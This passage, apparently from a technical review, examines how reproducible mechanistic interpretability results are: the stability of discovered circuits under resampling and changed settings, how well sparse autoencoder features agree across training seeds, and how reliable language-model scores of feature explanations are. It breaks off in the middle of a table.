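A steering vector made by averaging is stable because each new prompt shifts the average only a little. Researchers who look for circuits also average over prompts, but they then use the averages to decide whether to include each connection, and a small shift can reverse a decision. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate from a sample of prompts, with some uncertainty.

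### From scores to a graph

An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them in this analysis. The researcher starts by scoring each edge on each prompt:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the clean prompt, x′ is the corrupted prompt, Mₑ is the activation that edge e carries, and Y is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The first term comes from a run on the clean prompt with only edge e's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted prompt. The second comes from an unpatched run on the clean prompt. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.2, the score is −0.3.

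The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset and applies a selection rule, such as keeping the 20 edges whose averages have the largest absolute value. The selected edges form the circuit.

In this invented example, a researcher keeps the three strongest of five edges and repeats the procedure on a second dataset:

| Edge | Average score, dataset 1 | Average score, dataset 2 |
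|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.06 |

No average changed by more than 0.02, but D replaced C in the circuit. The two circuits share two of their four distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is only 0.5.

Such swaps are hard to prevent with more data. Suppose edges C and D have long-run average scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and each edge's scores vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. With 100 prompts, D would outrank C about 32% of the time. Reducing this to 2.5% would take about 1,800 prompts, or about 7,000 if the standard deviation were as large as the mean.

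### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were the name task, subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun) and Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt).

Computing exact scores takes about two forward passes for each edge on each prompt, or 65 million passes for 1,000 prompts on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues computed them only for that model, on the name task and Greater-Than. Their description of the experiment mentions only the name task, but their plots and list of limitations include both.

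Edge attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the exact scores. The standard deviation of its estimates across prompts often exceeded their mean, while that of the exact scores was about half their mean, so the approximation adds noise.

To test whole circuits, they used EAP-IG, a refined approximation that averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs. They reran the full procedure on 100 bootstrap datasets, on fresh datasets from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

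| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
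| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561, and about 88% at 0.79. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task. Across the five combinations with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap circuits agree much less than those from fresh datasets, which is odd because an average over a bootstrap resample should vary about as much as an average over a fresh dataset of the same size. The circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, also differed. For Llama on the name task, it was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh datasets. The two experiments probably differed in something besides resampling, such as the size of the datasets, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence about the bootstrap itself.

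GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because with the default settings that circuit has only one edge, which just has to rank first every time.

### Other settings, other circuits

Changing the method on fixed data could change a circuit even more. For Llama-Instruct on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with the most typical of them. One combination gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the typical 28-edge circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits had almost equal circuit errors, at 0.20 and 0.19. The difference in size partly explains the low overlap, since a 10-edge and a 28-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.36.

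On the name task, two circuits from the same model had an index of 0.071, and each had an error of 0.69. Both disagreed with the full model on most prompts, so neither explains the behaviour well. GPT-2 small on agreement is a more convincing case of two good explanations of one behaviour. There, a one-edge circuit and a 21-edge circuit had no edge in common and errors of only 0.06 and 0.05.

When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the selected edges also depended on the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

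Perfect determinism would remove none of this variation, because the datasets and the settings would still differ.

### Sampling and approximation error

If too little data were the only problem, the overlap would approach 1 as researchers added prompts. If the gradient approximation also lowered the overlap, a better approximation would raise it on the same amount of data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested this second prediction in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

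EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 and then to 4, and the output rises by 1 per unit of activation in the first step and stays constant in the second, for a total rise of 3. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2. CEAP, the method of Wu and colleagues, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3.

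They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and searched for circuits in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Approximation error therefore causes some of the instability, though some remained with CEAP.

Wu and colleagues also found that a model can use different edges for different sentence templates. On the agreement task, GPT-2 small's circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The average of 0.799 for paraphrases leaves out the agreement task, so the two results are consistent. The split suggests another source of variation, because a dataset that mixes such templates gives an average of two circuits, and that average depends on the proportions of the templates.

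### Several circuits that work equally well

A circuit is non-identifiable if researchers could not single it out even with unlimited data. Suppose a model computes an answer along two parallel paths, and either path is enough on its own. A circuit with only the first path reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only the second, so testing more prompts would not help a researcher choose between them.

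*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Méloux's group that enumerated every candidate explanation of small networks trained on simple logical functions. Many networks had several circuits with zero error, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. In the example with edges C and D, small samples give unstable circuits even though the long-run averages differ and enough data would settle the choice. A stable result also does not prove that a circuit is the only one that works. With unlimited data, a rule that keeps the 20 edges with the highest averages returns the same circuit every time (unless there are ties), even if another 20 edges would work just as well.

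The bootstrap results are also inconclusive. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. This could happen because the procedure alternated between distinct circuits or because a few edges were near the cut-off.

A more direct test is to search for alternative circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask to select edges in GPT-2 that solve the name task when all other edges are set to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.

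Fewer circuits qualified when the objective defined the behaviour more strictly. With another mask-training method, the lowest overlap between two circuits for the name task was 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and 0.064 when they only had to solve the task.

However, a circuit can succeed in isolation even if the full model works differently. Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that solves 86.7% of the name prompts through head 10.7. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a "negative" name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the full model. An optimiser allowed to switch off almost everything else can evidently find ways to reach the right answer that differ from the model's normal computation.

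The number of alternatives may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### A stable core

Circuits could also share a core of important edges while the rest change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their Jaccard index could hide such a core because it counts all edges equally. Their data show signs of one. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits for GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at all. Four of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, including the edge from head 9.9 to the output, which appeared in 84%.

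Makou and colleagues tested for a core in five Pythia models with a copying task, in which the model reads a list of unrelated words, sees the beginning of the list again and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from bands of rarer or more common words and added a control that mixed the bands. For each model and band, counting the control as a band, they extracted three circuits, 75 in total. They used ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

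The circuits contained different edges, even when they came from the same band. But edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms, so insensitive tests alone don't explain the result.

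Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a shared core, partly because they use a stricter measure. They trained 20 masks for the name task from different random starting points. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting circuits, only 20 appeared in all of them. But an edge that each run selects with a probability of 90% has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits, and if the runs had selected edges at random, the circuits would almost certainly have had no edge in common.

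Chen and colleagues also ran the search without letting it use any edge of the three-edge core circuit. It found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the name task as a whole, but it still found accurate circuits for each of the two name orders separately.

The evidence fits a mixture of causes. Sampling and approximation error move edges across the cut-off, and some tasks allow several circuits. A few edges recur across most settings, and a claim that one of these edges matters is better supported than a claim about the full list of edges.

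### A bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index reaches 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about eight of every nine edges. They call the figure tentative and ask for a wider discussion. In their own bootstrap experiment, only the single-edge circuit would meet the threshold.

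The threshold is much harder for small circuits to reach. Replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.5 in a three-edge circuit but only to 0.98 in a circuit of 100. Researchers should therefore report the circuit's size with the average. They should also report the overlap of each pair, because the average can hide two distinct groups of circuits.

Researchers can also keep only the stable part of a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete prompts at random, rerun the discovery on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if nearly all runs select it. In the invented example, this would keep edges A and B and drop C and D.

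On GPT-2 small, the best certified circuits solved every test prompt with 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits on the name task and 75% fewer on Greater-Than. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because Anani and colleagues tuned its settings for each task and reported the best. The method also mathematically guarantees that its decisions about edges will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to a certain number of prompts. That number is one with their default settings for image models, a deletion rate of 60% and a required agreement of 95%, so the guarantee falls far short of covering an entirely new dataset.

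### Different edges, similar steering vectors

Whether unstable edges matter depends on how researchers use the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors. It connects SAE features in different layers when the features are active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. It keeps the connections that are more common in examples of a behaviour than in contrasting examples, then averages the directions of the connected features in each layer.

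They drew two new sets of examples for Gemma-2-2B and compared the results:

| Measure | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard index of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Reduction in the behaviour (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Its edges changed more than those for toxicity, yet its steering vectors were more alike.

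Saadatinia and colleagues say the vectors are stable because the averaging depends little on exactly which edges enter the circuit. If all features pointed in unrelated directions, two equal-sized sets with a Jaccard index of J would give vectors with a cosine of 2J / (1 + J). This formula gives 0.93 for toxicity, slightly above the measured value, so averaging alone could explain that result. It gives only 0.77 for sycophancy, so the features that replaced one another in that circuit probably pointed in similar directions.

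With two resamples, each overlap comes from a single pair of circuits. Another of their tests shows that a circuit's function does not always survive resampling. When they kept the sycophantic examples and drew new contrasting examples from the same source, the edge overlap with the original circuit was 0.20, the cosine was 0.45, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of the edges and of the effect separately.

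Scores for a circuit's function can be erratic because of how they are calculated. A common score divides the change in output that the circuit produces by the change that the full model produces, so the ideal is 1. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extremely bad scores on single prompts usually came from such small denominators rather than from missing edges.

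### A correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66

Scores can also differ because two people compute different things under the same name. *The Story is Not the Science* checked 30 projects, including one in which an AI agent tried to find the circuit a language model uses to predict acronyms. MechEvalAgent repeated the work from the instructions and code. Its circuit overlapped with the original, but the logit correlation, which the project used to grade the circuit, was 0.72 instead of 0.66. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs.

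The original code computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. Repeating either version exactly would not have resolved the discrepancy. The human reviewer missed the problem, which was discovered only when someone compared the code with the description.

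## Sparse autoencoder features across training seeds

Training creates SAE features from random starting weights, so a second SAE trained on the same activations with a new seed may contain different features. By contrast, researchers who disagree about a circuit in GPT-2 small are still choosing from the same components, because head 9.9 is the same head in every analysis.

### How training produces a dictionary

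An SAE takes a language model's activation h for one token and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns h into a longer list z, with one activation for each feature, and the function σ sets most of these activations to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active features to give ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to ĥ.

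Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty

The first term is the reconstruction error, and α sets the strength of a penalty on active features. In a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero, and the usual penalty is the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because σ keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

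Swapping two features in a sparse autoencoder, along with their weights, leaves the loss unchanged, so a feature's index is arbitrary, as is an attention head's index in a retrained model. Researchers therefore have to match the features of two runs before comparing them.

### Matching two dictionaries

Most methods start from the cosines between decoder vectors. Suppose two runs, A and B, each learn three features with these cosines:

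| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in A with its most similar feature in B, even if another feature in A has the same match. Here, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. One-to-one matching gives each feature a different partner and maximises the total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 1.95.

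Researchers often count a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner is at least 0.7. By that rule, A shares two of its three features with B under nearest-neighbour matching but only one under one-to-one matching.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses no threshold. It averages the absolute cosines of the n one-to-one pairs:

MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

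In the example, the MCC is 1.95 / 3, or 0.65. An MCC of 0.80 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80, or that 80% of the pairs are identical and the rest are at right angles, so it cannot be read as a share of features.

In large dictionaries, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching usually give similar results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two methods matched. Requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can change the results far more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs from three seeds on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature in another run, but only 1.7% counted as shared when the one-to-one matches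 for encoder and decoder had to agree.

Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.7, even though that corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserved its internal geometry but destroyed any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no feature had a cosine above 0.7 with any feature in the other dictionary.

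### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the stricter criterion, which counts a feature as shared only if one-to-one matching gives it the same counterpart for the encoder and the decoder, with cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. Their SAEs differed only in the seed for the initial weights and processed the same data in the same order. Two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

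Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one run had no partner in any of the other eight. The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or raised k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

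Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in May 2025 as a position paper. They ask researchers to report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If features change with the seed, researchers have to interpret them again after each training run, and a circuit built from them is hard to replicate.

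Song and colleagues reached an MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs of 16,384 features, trained on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations. For each type of SAE, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest MCC over three runs. They therefore tuned for consistency, and an SAE tuned for reconstruction might score lower. Their result is not directly comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, who used a larger dictionary, a different part of the model and a stricter criterion. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% could have passed a threshold of 0.7.

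The two groups also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent and ReLU SAEs less consistent. They chose the settings for each type to maximise the MCC, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features, which lower the average. Rare features also agreed less in TopK SAEs, where the mean cosine similarity was 0.51 for features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens in a million and 0.96 for the most active ones.

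Song and colleagues support their preference for TopK with a theorem. It shows that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from order and scale, if every activation is an exact sum of k features in only one way and both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. But the theorem also assumes a set of examples that grows extremely fast with the size of the dictionary. For 16,384 features and k = 64, its formula gives about 10³⁶³ examples, so it cannot guarantee anything about an SAE trained on a billion tokens.

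Even within layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the reported share of features that recur across seeds varies widely. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of features in ordinary TopK SAEs had a match in another run with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Lim and colleagues found such a match in both of two other runs for 64% of features at k = 64, but only 3% at k = 256. Training length may explain part of the gap. Excluding features that recurred in only one of the two other runs, Lim and colleagues found that the share recurring in both rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

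### Fifteen features and five seeds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, report much higher agreement for an SAE with only 15 features. They trained it on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of the model's written reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features matched one to one with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

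In the table, the ten pairs of runs each matched on 12 to 15 of their 15 features, for a total of 140 out of 150, which agrees with the average. Seeds 3, 4 and 5 matched one another completely, so every mismatch involved seed 1 or seed 2.

The matched features may not really be the same. Venhoff and colleagues also measured the cosines between features within one dictionary and describe them as "consistently very high (near 1.0)" across their SAE configurations. If this holds for the 15-feature SAE, its features all point in similar directions, and two different features could easily have a cosine above 0.7 and be counted as a match. The cosines of wrong pairs, such as feature 1 in one run and the partner of feature 2 in another, would show whether the threshold separates true matches from false ones. High agreement in a small dictionary would fit the trend that Paulo and Belrose found, but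 without this check the 93.3% figure is weak evidence for it.

### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

The share of features that two runs have in common does not show which features would return in a third. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. All of them processed the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated

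reappearance probability = (number of other SAEs with a match) / 95

where a match is any feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

The average probability that a feature returned in another run was about 0.75, but few features were close to the average. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between. Separating these groups takes many runs. A feature with a probability of 0.75 has a 56% chance of returning in both of two other runs, so with three seeds it would often look like one that always returns.

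Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Automatic explanations of unstable features more often described spelling, such as words starting with "wr", while those of stable features more often described phrases, such as "no longer".

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the features matter by setting some of them to zero and measuring the explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features activate less often. By the average frequencies, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Removing stable features still harmed the reconstruction much more. It also harmed the language model's next-token predictions more when the altered reconstruction replaced the original activation.

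Average scores can therefore be similar across seeds even when the features differ. Explained variance depends mainly on the stable features, so two SAEs can have almost the same value even if none of their unstable features match. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the final loss stayed between 0.693 and 0.695 for all five seeds, although up to three of 15 features had no match in some runs.

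The type of SAE made a large difference on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
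| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of k) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In other models and layers, the share ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 47% in a dictionary of 65,536 features for Pythia-160M.

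### Two sets of axes for one plane

A feature that fails to return may still describe something that every run finds. Suppose that part of a model's activations lie in a plane. One run learns four features that point right, up, left and down, and another learns four that point along the diagonals. The two runs describe the point (3, 1) as

first run: 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

second run: 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71)

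Both sets reconstruct the point exactly with two active features, and can do the same for any other point in the plane. A TopK SAE with k = 2 would have the same loss with either set, so the random starting weights could determine which one it learns.

Each diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with the nearest axis, so these features would just pass the 0.7 threshold. With more dimensions, features can fail it. In three dimensions, for example, a direction equally far from every axis has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. The matching procedure would then count the feature as missing, even though both runs cover the same space.

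The tie can break if the activations cluster along particular directions. The point (3, 0) needs one feature in the first run and two in the second. An L1 penalty is lower for the first run, where the activations add up to 3, than for the second, where they add up to 4.24. A TopK SAE that is allowed two features incurs no extra loss for the second. This may partly explain why ReLU SAEs are more stable and why TopK SAEs become less stable as k rises.

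Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared spaces in GPT-2. The main directions among one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as for the features they were computed from. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on other runs. Unstable features from different seeds thus tend to lie in the same region of activation space.

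However, the region is much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated that its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it really uses, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, or about 450 to 500. An equal number of stable features had an effective rank of about 620. A random 450-dimensional space would capture 59% of an average vector's squared length, so two spaces of this size overlap a good deal by chance. The transfer of the leading directions is therefore better evidence than the overlap of the whole region.

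Gerasimov and colleagues showed on artificial data that the mechanism can work. They created 80 features that pointed in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 that lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on sums of eight features. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The plane itself reappeared more reliably than chance would predict. They do not claim that this accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

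### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

Researchers should discard an unstable feature if it is an artefact of the starting weights. But if it belongs to one of several valid descriptions of the model, as with the circuits that solve a task equally well, discarding it could lose information about the model.

Rarity and weak effects both suggest that a feature is an artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. Features that recur across seeds therefore seem to depend on something the language model has learned.

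Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary reappeared more often across training seeds than isolated features did. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region offers more ways to choose the axes. They suggest that isolated features may be accidents of initialisation.

Two runs can disagree even though both are accurate. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160. The SAEs' features matched the true ones with an MCC of 0.95, but features from different runs matched one another with an MCC of only 0.77. Because the SAEs had twice as many features as necessary, each run could represent the true features in several good ways. Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched features with clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity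 with its partner in the other run was just 0.10.

Lim and colleagues offer evidence against one version of the subspace explanation. In a shared subspace, a feature might pass the 0.7 threshold by matching any nearby direction in the other run. But matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had a median correlation of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that a match usually identifies the same feature. It reveals little about unmatched features, which Gerasimov and colleagues set out to explain, so the two findings are compatible.

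The unstable features probably include both artefacts and alternative descriptions. To tell them apart, researchers could express an unstable feature from one run as a combination of another run's features, then steer the model with each version and compare the results. Lim and colleagues note that even features active on the same tokens may have different causal effects.

A feature that returns in every run could still be made up of other features, so stability does not make it a basic unit of the model's computation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained further SAEs on an SAE's features and split one for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

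### Making dictionaries agree

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs into one dictionary, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities. They used these to initialize a new SAE and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough.

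The pooled SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on two standard benchmarks and slightly lower on two others, SCR and TPP. The lower scores are weak evidence against pooling, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using either benchmark to evaluate SAEs. A more serious drawback is that pooling selects for features that recur across seeds, so it could remove a rare feature that matters for safety. Some of the pooled features also became less stable during the brief training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

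Archetypal SAEs tie each feature to typical examples from the training data, so the starting weights have less influence on the result. The method comes from work on vision models and is so far unproven for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text.

Ordered dictionaries are trained so that the first few features alone reconstruct the activations as well as they can, then the first few dozen, and so on. This gives the features a fixed order and can break ties between sets of axes, unless the activations vary equally in every direction. HierarchicalTopK applies a related idea by training one dictionary for several values of k. In the table above, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% and the explained variance from 0.892 to 0.876.

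Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict criterion in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left most features permanently inactive. In one SAE, only 1,699 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this.

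### Keeping one dictionary

Fixing the seed lets a laboratory train the same SAE again, although publishing the trained weights is safer. Every team that studies feature 4,021 then studies the same direction, so they can check one another's explanations and steering results. But other seeds would produce different SAEs, and sharing one gives no reason to prefer it to the others. A claim that the language model itself has a certain feature needs evidence from SAEs trained with at least a few more seeds.

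When retraining takes too much compute, statistics from a single run can roughly predict which features would return in other runs. Lim and colleagues combined six of them, including crowding and activation frequency, and reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for frequency alone. They left out features that returned in only one of the two other runs, which are probably the hardest to classify, so accuracy over a whole dictionary would be lower.

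Most of the figures may overstate how well features reproduce across seeds. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed only the initial weights and kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues expect that a shared order makes features easier to match.

Researchers have successfully matched features between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on a shared seed. DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

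## Scores given by language models to feature explanations

Researchers who use a single published dictionary still have to find out what its thousands of features respond to. Language models now do most of this work by writing and scoring explanations. Researchers use the scores to choose features and compare types of SAE, so they need to know whether scoring the explanations again would give similar numbers.

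### From activations to a score

Van der Ben and colleagues tested a typical pipeline. A program runs the language model on 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each and collects the ten on which a feature is most active. One language model, the explainer, reads these passages and describes their common pattern in a sentence or two. Another, the judge, receives the explanation and a set of test passages. Its answers give four scores:

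| Score | The judge's task | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is, from 0 to 10 | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Decide whether each passage fits the explanation | AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the explanation | AUROC |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage expresses the concept, from 0 to 2 | Average precision |

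Suppose the explanation is "words about the sea", and the judge accepts eight of ten passages on which the feature was active and three of ten random ones. It was right about 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, so the detection score is 0.75. (With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of these two shares.)

To compute purity, the program drops passages with the middle rating and sorts the rest by activation. At each passage that contains the concept, it calculates the share of passages up to that point that contain it, then averages these shares. If the concept appears only in the first, second and fourth passages, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the purity score is 0.92.

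Because every step can involve chance, a new run may use different passages, mark different tokens, produce a differently worded explanation or get different answers from the judge. A seed in the researcher's script fixes the passages and marked tokens, but not the text that a hosted language model returns.

### Changing one part at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. They varied four parts of the pipeline in turn, usually with about 250 features:

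- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random samples of ten passages, each from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, given the same passages.
- **Wording:** the original explanation and three paraphrases, scored on the same passages.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. The table gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

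| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
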